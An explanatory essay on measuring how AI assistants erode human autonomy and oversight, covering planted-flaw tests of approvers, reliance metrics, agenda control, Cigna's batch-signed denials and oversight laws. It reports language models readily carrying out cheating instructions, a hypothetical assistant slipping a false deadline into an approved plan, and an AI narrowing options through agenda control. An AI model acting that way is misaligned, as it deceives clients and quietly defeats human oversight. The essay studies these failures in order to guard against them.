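If her manager looked only at the approval rate, he would see no change over twelve weeks. That rate covers only the assistant's proposals, so it can't show that they now fill most of her week.

With just twenty actions a week, chance could easily move the weekly share by 20 points in either direction. Over four weeks, the margin shrinks to about 10 points. A fall from 70% to 60% between two Mondays therefore means very little, but a fall from 70% to 20% over twelve weeks is much too large to be chance.

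However, the share can also fall when Ruth has given up nothing. If she still started fourteen actions a week and the assistant added fifty reminders that she would not have had time to send, her share would be 14/64, or 22%. The company should therefore report the number of actions she starts as well as the share. In the log, that number also falls, from fourteen to four.

The result also depends on what counts as one action. If six of the assistant's sixteen actions in week 12 are renewal reminders, and the company counts them as a single task, Ruth's share rises to 4/15, or 27%. If the company counts hours instead, and Ruth spent ten hours on her own four actions, which were long visits, and six on the assistant's sixteen, her share is 63%. None of these figures is wrong, but the company has to choose one method before it starts and keep to it.

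It can also be hard to say where an action came from. Many of Ruth's fourteen actions in week 1 may have started with a client's complaint, so a good log would record requests from clients and managers separately. Ruth may also type in an idea she got from the assistant's summary of her inbox, and the log would list it as hers.

The company could count goals in the same way. In September Ruth has one goal, which she set herself. If she approves the introductions to hospital groups, she gains a second, which the assistant proposed. Her initiative share for goals would then drop from 100% to 50%, though three introductions would barely change her share of actions. None of the studies described so far has counted goals like this, but it would be a direct way to notice when an assistant starts to supply them.

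### Planting a flaw

The initiative share shows who proposed something but not whether anyone checked it. A seeded error test does show this, at least for the kind of flaw the tester plants:

detection = planted flaws stopped / planted flaws shown

Someone who rejects everything would have a detection rate of 100%, so the tester also needs the false rejection rate. The detection rate minus the false rejection rate is 0 for someone who clicks at random and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes.

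When Anthropic planted 1,053 dangerous commands among Claude Code's permission requests, it also ran its automated check on them. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. It let 116 through, and testers blocked only six of those, or about 5%. For a company that already has an automated check, that 5% is more useful than the 13.6% of all the planted commands that testers blocked, because it estimates how much human review adds. But the testers weren't working as a backup to the check, and might have behaved differently if they had been.

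A test like this gives only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. If Ruth's company plants one flaw a month and she catches three in a year, her observed rate is 25%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. If ten account managers together catch 30 of 120, the range narrows to roughly 18% to 34%. Companies can therefore use the test to judge a team or an interface, but shouldn't use it to rank employees.

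Planting a wrong price tests whether Ruth reads the drafts, but the tester has to plant an omission to learn whether she would notice that the family firms have disappeared. Suppose Ruth writes down in September the five clients she would least like to neglect. In November, the tester picks one who is due a call, removes that client from the plan, and sees whether Ruth puts it back. If she doesn't, she may have missed the gap or changed her mind about the client, so the tester has to ask her.

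Planted flaws must be harmless, as they were in Anthropic's test, and rare. If every Monday plan contained one, Ruth would soon read more carefully than usual, and the test would overestimate her ordinary attention.

### Counting overrides and edits

Companies often record how frequently people reject or change a proposal, so this measure is much cheaper than a seeded test. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux includes it among the trends worth watching, along with how much time people have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI handles.

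A falling override rate is as hard to interpret as a high approval rate. Suppose Ruth catches 80% of flawed items and never rejects a good one. If the assistant improves and its share of flawed items falls from 10% to 2%, her override rate drops from 8% to 1.6%, although she is just as careful as before. As *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) explains, a person complements an AI by following its correct recommendations and overriding the others. A raw override rate does not distinguish between correct and incorrect recommendations.

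*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it helps to measure how often people follow correct advice separately from how often they override wrong advice. In this experiment, adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Since there was no sign that they had become better at catching mistakes, the overall score must have risen because they followed correct advice more often.

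The company would also learn more from edits by counting changes to the wording, timing, action and client separately. Suppose Ruth makes thirty changes to the assistant's plans in twelve weeks. If twenty-seven correct the wording, two move a meeting and one replaces a client, she has mostly been proofreading rather than actively supervising, and the total alone would not show this.

### Comparing answers before and after advice

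Psychologists who study advice usually ask people for their own answer first, then show them the advice and let them answer again. This makes several measures possible. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the advice / decisions that differed from it at first

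The agreement fraction can be high just because the person and the AI had the same idea. The switch fraction avoids this by leaving out cases where they agreed from the start. When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move towards the AI's answer. If Ruth would have offered the bakery 2% off, the assistant suggests 4% and she settles on 3.5%, she has moved three-quarters of the way, so the weight is 0.75.

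None of these measures shows whether she was right to move. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that do:

relative AI reliance = cases where she switched to correct advice / cases where she was wrong at first and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance = cases where she kept her correct answer / cases where she was correct at first and the advice was wrong

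Suppose Ruth and the assistant initially disagree about fifteen renewal offers, and the company later learns who was right. The assistant was right in ten cases, and Ruth switched to its answer in eight of them, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. She was right in the other five but kept her own answer only once, so her relative self-reliance is 20%. She gave way 80% of the time whether the advice was good or bad, so the first ratio alone would overstate how well she judges advice.

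Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios with 200 participants, who had to decide whether hotel reviews were fake. Each person judged 16 reviews. After each answer, they saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. Some participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's verdict.

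| Measure | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |

Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI recommended. This casts doubt on Schemmer and colleagues' reading of the 71.9% as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice. With explanations, the gap grew to about eight points, which suggests some ability to tell correct advice from wrong. Studies should therefore always report both the rate of accepting correct advice and the rate of rejecting wrong advice. If the two add up to about 100%, the person isn't distinguishing good advice from bad.

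At half past eight on Monday, Ruth has no first answer, because the assistant's plan arrives before she has thought about the week. Without a first answer, nobody can calculate the switch fraction or the weight of advice. Schemmer and colleagues note that if researchers don't record the initial decision, they can't trace what the person would have done without the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise assumes that researchers know what the person predicted before seeing the recommendation.

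Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They found no agreed metric, but 20 of the studies used a sequential procedure like Schemmer's. The most developed measures of reliance thus assume that a person makes a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, an order that an AI-initiated plan reverses.

On a few Mondays, an employer could hide the assistant's plan until Ruth has written her own list. The employer still wouldn't know which fourteen clients were the right ones to call, because it can't see what would have happened if she had called the others. It could use the ratios only for narrower questions that have a right answer, such as whether an invoice was overdue. Ruth would also probably read the assistant's plan more critically after writing her own, so the results would overstate how well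 she reviews it on an ordinary Monday.

### Taking the assistant away

To find out whether a skill has faded, someone has to test the person without the assistant, both before she starts using it and later:

skill retained = unassisted score now / unassisted score before

The colonoscopy studies worked this way. The experienced Polish doctors kept 79% of their earlier detection rate, and the experienced Norwegian doctors kept 96%. Both figures are as uncertain as the studies behind them.

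Planning has no measure as simple as a count of growths found, but a company could build a test from its records. It could give Ruth twenty old client files, without telling her that five of those clients left within six months, and ask which five she would contact first. If she picks four of the five clients who left in a September test and three in a December test, her second score is 75% of her first. With so few files, the difference could easily be luck, so the company would need to use several sets of files or test a whole team.

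This test favours people who are good at reading records. It can't show whether Ruth would have noticed a purchasing manager sounding flat on the phone, which may be the skill she most needs. She might also do badly on her first Monday without the assistant because her routine is disrupted, then recover by the third, so a single bad day is weak evidence of a lost skill. A low score doesn't always mean a loss of autonomy either, since Ruth may have been happy to give up watching renewal dates.

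A company might retain less capacity for human decision-making than its employees' individual scores suggest. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. This takes people with the expertise, institutional knowledge, and working arrangements for making decisions together. Ruth might still be able to plan a week, but if nobody else remembers how the team used to share out its clients, the company can't easily go back to planning without AI.

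### Feeling in control

The sense of agency is psychologists' term for the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events. Researchers commonly measure it by asking people to rate how much control they felt, according to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. They can also measure it indirectly through intentional binding, an effect in which the time between an action and its result seems shorter when the action is voluntary than when a similar movement is involuntary. Researchers ask people to estimate the delay and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

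*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both methods with 13 people in a simple flight simulator. When another aircraft blocked the route, participants had to change course. The table shows the four ways of dividing the job.

| Version | Chooses the new heading | Sets it on the controls | Presses the key to start the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least automated | Person | Person | Person |
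| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Fully automated | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In the third version, the person only presses a key to start what the computer has prepared, which is very close to pressing Ruth's large button.

After each turn, a message showed whether the conflict was over, and participants estimated how long it had taken to appear (the real delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds). At the end of each version, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With every step towards full automation, the estimates became longer and the ratings lower. The average correlation between the two measures within each person was −0.84.

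The key press was the same in the first three versions, so it can't be the only thing that makes people feel in control. Choosing the heading and setting it must have contributed too. This suggests that giving people only the final approval may weaken their sense of agency, even though nothing happens without it.

The experiment was small, and the participants weren't pilots. Automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay, and the researchers could only guess why. Intentional binding would also be hard to use with Ruth, because she waits until March to learn whether the bakery has renewed, and nobody knows whether the effect exists over months.

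Ratings are easier to collect, but people can feel in control without having much control. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote their own rules for an agent stopped fewer of its unrequested actions than those who approved actions individually, yet reported feeling as much control. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* reports that a system's reliability also affects how much control its operators feel, so if Ruth's rating changes after a software update, the company can't assume that she is making more or fewer of the decisions.

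### Asking people how much freedom their job gives them

Work psychologists have measured job autonomy with questionnaires for decades. James Breaugh's Work Autonomy Scales (1985) have nine statements, three each on workers' autonomy over their methods, their scheduling, and the criteria by which others judge their work. Frederick Morgeson and Stephen Humphrey's Work Design Questionnaire (2006) covers autonomy over methods, scheduling, and decision-making. In both, people rate how far they agree with each statement, and researchers average the ratings for each kind of autonomy.

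These scales measure what a job allows, so Ruth could truthfully give the same answers in week 12 as in week 1, although she now starts four actions instead of fourteen. Even her answers to Breaugh's statements about criteria, which come closest to the question of goals, could stay the same, because she is still free to decide what she wants to achieve in her job, although the assistant ranks her clients by contract value.

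A company could supplement the scales with questions about what people did, such as "How many of the clients you contacted last week did you choose yourself?" Ruth would have to remember accurately, but the company could compare her answer with the log. A discrepancy, such as twelve in her answer and four in the log, would also be useful information.

Britain has one of the longest national records of autonomy at work. In its Skills and Employment Survey, employees rate how much influence they have over how hard they work, what tasks they do, how they do them and the quality standards they work to. They answer on a scale from 1 ("not much at all") to 4 ("a great deal"). The researchers average the four scores, round the result, and count a 4 as high discretion.

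In 1992, 62% of employees had high discretion, according to WISERD's *Who’s thriving, who’s struggling and who’s stuck at the kitchen table*. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, reports that the proportion was 44% in 2012 and 34% in 2024. The recent decline was especially sharp in associate professional and caring occupations, and in sales occupations such as Ruth's.

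AI agents can't have caused this decline in discretion, because much of it came between 1992 and 2001, and most of the latest interviews took place in 2024, before products like Muse and Dots existed. The survey is still useful as a baseline because it shows that discretion was already falling. An employer that saw the same decline after introducing an assistant might blame the assistant for a much older trend.

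The survey also shows that a formal say doesn't guarantee influence. In 2024, 74% of employees reported that management held meetings where they could express their views, but only 28% thought they had much influence over decisions that affected their work. A company that measures autonomy by counting employees' opportunities to approve AI plans could similarly overestimate their influence.

People with high discretion were more often very or completely satisfied with their jobs (64%, compared with 46% of others). Jobs with high discretion may also be better in other ways, so the difference doesn't show how much satisfaction people would lose if an AI assistant took over their decisions. The 2024 figures come from 2,824 interviews, and only 32% of the people selected took part.

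### Why an unused veto still scores well

Information theory offers a more abstract measure called empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what the agent later perceives:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later state and p(a) is a way of choosing actions, given as a probability for each. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between actions and later states. It measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

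I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the state before one knows the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If every action has a fixed result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

Ruth can approve or reject each of the fourteen items in her plan, so she can produce 2¹⁴, or 16,384, different weeks. That gives her an empowerment of 14 bits. The table compares this with the information her answers actually carry.

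| What Ruth does | Empowerment | Information in her answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 14 bits | 0 bits |
| Rejects each item with a 1-in-20 chance | 14 bits | 4 bits |
| Tosses a coin for each item | 14 bits | 14 bits |

If Ruth always approves, nobody learns anything from her answers because they were never in doubt. Her empowerment stays at 14 bits because the formula takes the maximum over everything she *could* do, so a veto she never uses counts as much as one she uses wisely. Salge and colleagues explain that empowerment measures an agent's potential to change the future, whether or not the agent does so.

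Measuring only the information in her actual answers wouldn't solve the problem, since she would get the highest score by tossing a coin.

The formula for empowerment also leaves out effort. If Ruth could contact any combination of her forty clients, her empowerment would be 40 bits. A plan that let her only approve or reject each of fourteen clients would reduce it to 14 bits, so the measure can detect a narrower choice. But if she can still add any of the other twenty-six by spending four minutes on each, her empowerment is 40 bits again, even though she may never have time to add them.

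*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes another way to get a misleading score. In its example, a person has four possible goals and takes three steps. A robot can either let her flip seven switches unrelated to any of the goals, or let her reach whichever goal she wants. The switches give her 9 bits of empowerment and the goals only about 3.7, so a robot that tried to maximise her empowerment would give her the switches. Ruth's assistant could do something similar by letting her choose the greeting, font and sending time of every email, but not the client.

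One alternative measure is how likely a person would be to attain each goal she might have if she tried. Another is goal revelation, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' term for how much an observer could learn about her goal from what happened. If Ruth's week would have been the same whether she cared most about large accounts or about the family firms, goal revelation is zero. This is close to the definition of passive approval, in which the person would have given the same answer to a different proposal.

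A company can estimate a minimum for goal revelation from its records. Suppose each account manager writes down one of four priorities every Friday, and a colleague later checks which of the four the following week's work served. Let P be the share of weeks that served the stated priority, and Q the average share of all four priorities that a week served. Q is then the success rate to expect by chance. If the four priorities are equally common, goal revelation is at least

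P × log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

Suppose 80% of weeks serve the stated priority and an average week serves two of the four priorities. Then P is 0.8, Q is 0.5, and the minimum is 0.28 bits out of a possible 2. If P were also 0.5, the minimum would be zero, and these records would give no evidence that what people want affects their week.

Before interpreting the number of bits, the company should check that P is larger than Q. If only 20% of weeks served the stated priority, the minimum would again be 0.28 bits, because a person's priority can also be inferred from plans that reliably defeat it. The measure is also limited because people can choose only from the four priorities on the company's list. And if the assistant has persuaded Ruth that she prefers large accounts, her weeks will match her stated priority perfectly, but the company can't tell from the measure where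 that priority came from.

### Measuring who decides in a group

Committees or teams make many professional decisions. Moon and Boudreaux's report for RAND models these decisions with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. The central idea is a decisive coalition, a set of members who can determine the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would end this power.

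Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. The table applies these measures to an imaginary committee that sets prices at Ruth's company by majority vote.

| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 3 |
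| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| One AI system | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the company automates two members' work and removes their seats, three people remain. Moon and Boudreaux call this human disenfranchisement. If the company instead gives those seats to AI systems, which they call AI enfranchisement, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same, but the three people can now get their way without an AI only if they all agree.

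In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is also true of a firm whose owner decides everything, so it doesn't prove that an AI has taken over. The company also has to check who belongs to the coalition.

The remaining mechanism, agenda control, is the closest to Ruth's situation. Suppose all five people keep their votes, but an AI chooses which two of thirty offers they consider. Ten minimal coalitions can still decide between those two, but none can choose any of the other twenty-eight, so a count that covers only the offers on the ballot would miss the change. Boudreaux told RAND that this is the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about options they never see.

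Control of the agenda can matter more than a vote. *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2002) analyses a system in which members take turns making proposals, the group votes on each one immediately, and each successful proposal replaces the previous one. Under a range of natural conditions, whoever proposes last is effectively a dictator. This result depends on several voters with competing interests, so it doesn't apply directly to Ruth, who is the only person voting on her Monday plan.

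Agenda control over one person's work is easier to measure. Ruth's company can count how many of her forty clients appeared in at least one plan over twelve weeks. If thirty-one did, the company can list the other nine. That list would include the family firms, whose absence would not show up in approval rates, edit counts or tests with ordinary planted flaws.

RAND's model has the same limitation as empowerment, because it describes who could decide rather than who does. Five committee members who approve whatever an AI recommends still form ten all-human coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux also offer only a theory and metrics, and do not measure real organisations. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. These would have to examine people as well as software. In HumanAgencyBench, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) score only how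 assistants respond.

### A small set of measures for an organisation

A company doesn't need all of these measures. Four would cover most of what could go wrong for Ruth, and her employer could collect them without much specialist help.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Number and share of actions each person started over four weeks, with goals counted separately | Calendars and sent emails from the same season before the assistant |
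| Detection | Planted flaws stopped minus good items rejected, for the whole team, with some omissions among the flaws | The first month of use, and each person's written priorities from before it |
| Coverage | Clients who appeared in any plan over twelve weeks, with a list of those who didn't | Clients each person contacted over twelve weeks before the assistant |
| Unassisted planning | Score on old client files, once a quarter | The same exercise before the assistant, with different files |

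Establishing a baseline is the hardest part of measuring a loss of autonomy, because a company usually thinks of measuring only after the AI assistant has arrived. It can often reconstruct who started what from old calendars and emails, but it can't test how well an employee planned alone before then. A new recruit who has always had an assistant has no baseline, so the company can only compare them with colleagues who learned the job without one.

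Even a good baseline isn't enough if other things change at the same time. Packaging orders may rise before Christmas, so Ruth might start fewer actions of her own in December with or without an assistant. To account for this, the company could randomly choose half of the team to get the assistant three months later. If initiative fell by 50 points among those with the assistant and by 10 among those still waiting, the assistant probably caused about 40 points of the drop.

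The four measures also need to be read together. If Ruth's initiative falls but she still catches most planted flaws and nobody she cares about disappears from the plans, she has probably just handed over routine work. If initiative and coverage fall together, her manager should show her the nine missing names and ask which she would have called, since she may be glad to have dropped some of them.

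He should not set her a target for initiative, because she could meet it by spending Sunday evening typing in the clients she expects the assistant to suggest on Monday. Her share would go back up to 70%, but the family firms would still not get a call.

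## Who answers for a plan that a professional only signed off?

Suppose Ruth approves "remind the late payers", the assistant sends final legal warnings, and a client of ten years leaves. The log shows that Ruth approved the item at 8:31. Formally, the warnings were her decision, because nothing would have gone out without her permission. But she never considered sending a legal warning, so it is hard to say that she decided to send one.

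*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for meaningful human control that help separate formal sign-off from a real decision. The system's behaviour must respond to the person's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. Ruth wanted to remind her clients because she wanted to keep them, and the warning took no account of that. The log leads back to her, but she didn't understand what the assistant would send.

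The client can probably still hold Ruth's company responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed. Inside the company, though, the blame may well fall on Ruth. A commentary in the National Law Review advises employers that an AI agent can't answer for its mistakes, so responsibility falls on the employee who deployed it for the task.

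### Doctors who signed in batches

The best-documented case of mass sign-off is PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the American health insurer Cigna that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023. The software, which is not an AI agent, checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those for which Cigna considers the treatment necessary. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial.

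Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one recalled that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 75 doctors for those two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors, and that reviewing small claims could cost more than paying them.

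When Ruth skips a check, she and her employer bear most of the loss, but a patient whose claim was wrongly denied by a Cigna doctor could face a bill for a few hundred dollars. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. An insurer that weighed only its own costs would therefore check too little, even if it calculated them perfectly.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the few who appealed. Cigna had refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed he was short of vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

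Cigna replied publicly that PxDx is simple code-matching without algorithms or AI, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and applies only after patients have received treatment. Cigna also said it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, but that figure doesn't measure how carefully doctors reviewed the other 6%.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their cases, Cigna said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

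Patients sued Cigna in 2023, partly because their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors had made the decisions because they used the algorithmic system. In March 2025, federal judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading of the plans, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

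Drozd let some of the plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly. He dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. Cigna could therefore lose over whether a doctor made the decisions, even if it had good grounds for most of its denials.

The ruling addressed only whether the complaint was plausible, and no court has yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). The timetable both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would give Cigna until January 11, 2027 to oppose the request and the plaintiffs until March 15 to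 reply. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### The moral crumple zone

Cigna's denial letters carried the names of individual doctors, not of the people who designed the batches. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes more generally how people with limited control over an automated system take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

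One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it, and designers had built a misleading control room.

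Someone whose only job is to watch an automated system can also be blamed when it fails. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later found that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the safety features Volvo had built into the car were off whenever that software was driving. The driver, who had been looking down, eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber.

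The pattern isn't universal. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, lawsuits and news coverage blamed the manufacturer. The accidents had come to light only after months of inquiries, and the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish expects misplaced blame mostly right after a well-publicised accident. She writes about public perceptions of fault rather than legal liability, though she thinks those perceptions can influence liability.

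Ruth would make a convenient crumple zone, because her timestamped approval is in the log, while it might take weeks to find out why the assistant chose that letter. But she may still be partly to blame. Nobody gave her a monthly scorecard for speed, as Cigna did with its doctors, and she could have opened the draft. She may also be responsible less for what she did at 8:31 than for deciding earlier to stop reading the drafts. Her company shares that responsibility if it knew that people approve these plans unread and relied on their approval anyway.

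### Leaving the dishonest part to the machine

So far the approver has been careless at worst, but people may also delegate to benefit from something they wouldn't do themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nature, 2025). In the basic task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying.

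About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. Among others who had to leave the reporting to a machine, honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each roll, such as "if it is a two, report a two", but only 12% to 16% were honest when they set a dial between maximising accuracy and maximising profit. People who chose example data to train the machine fell in between.

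Someone who sets a goal can profit from a lie without spelling it out, as a rule for cheating would require. Ruth's instruction to keep all forty accounts is much closer to a goal than to a rule. Suppose the assistant plans to tell the bakery that its discount ends on Friday, when there is no such deadline. Ruth would never write that herself, but she might approve it as one of fourteen items in a plan.

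The comparison is limited because people in these experiments gave the instructions but didn't approve a draft, where an honest person might have spotted the lie. Participants also knew what they stood to gain and chose how far to pursue it, so the results don't show how people behave when a machine proposes the goal.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, either for a human helper or for a language model. People didn't always ask the model to cheat more, but the models were far more likely than human helpers to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often. Still, a secretary who objects to a false deadline gives her boss a chance to reconsider, which the boss loses if an assistant simply complies.

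### Do rules that require a human help?

A common response is to require a person to oversee the machine. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines that do this. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a person be free to depart from its advice, and some require the person's involvement to be "meaningful".

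Green objects that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. The experiments on automation bias fit this, as does the low rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. Green also argues that the policies can make matters worse as a result. An agency can justify adopting an algorithm by pointing to the person who will check it, even if it couldn't justify the algorithm otherwise. The requirement then creates the moral crumple zone, because the agency and the vendor can blame that person when the algorithm causes harm.

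Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it won approval. He doesn't conclude that machines should decide alone. His proposal is for governments, but an employer could adopt part of it by running a seeded error test before relying on its staff's approvals.

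One reply is that oversight fails mainly when organisations set it up badly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from an academic seminar, counts oversight as effective only if it makes harm less frequent and less severe. Under this framework, organisations have to design and test oversight, and can spread it over several people and levels. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva says that reviewers need the authority to stop a decision without suffering for using it, because otherwise nobody will use it.

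The evidence partly supports this reply. People in Yan's experiment stopped nearly 60% of an agent's unrequested actions when they could read plain descriptions of them, but they let the other 40% or so through. The result also doesn't address Green's point about timing, because organisations usually introduce the system first and find out later, if ever, whether anyone can oversee it.

The Cigna case suggests another reply, which is that a requirement for human review can protect a bad system for years and later give people grounds to sue over it. The patients could challenge the 1.2-second reviews because their plans promised a doctor's decision. Without that promise, they would have had to argue about each blood test. Such a challenge is possible only if somebody discovers how the reviews were done, which in this case took leaked records and former employees willing to talk.

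### What counts as human involvement in law

Much also depends on how precisely a law describes the human reviewer's role. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

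The word "solely" seems to encourage what Green fears, since an organisation could escape the rule by adding someone to press a button. European data protection authorities partly closed this gap in guidelines adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

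In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case involved a woman who had been refused a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated her score. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

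A person's passive approval at the end of the process no longer settles who answers for the result, because a court can ask how far the machine's output had already determined it. This can be hard to establish, since a lender that follows nearly every score might be careless or might have checked each one and agreed.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as a tendency overseers should remain aware of. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

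These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

California has the most exact definition of the three. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Businesses already using it must comply by January 1, 2027, which includes notifying people and, in many cases, letting them opt out. The rules don't apply if a person is really involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

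| | Knowledge | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Competence to change the decision, and all the relevant data | No minimum | To change the decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's abilities and limits, how to read its output, and the risk of automation bias | No minimum | To disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system |
| California's privacy regulations | How to interpret and use the output | No minimum, but enough to analyse the output and other information | To make or change the decision |

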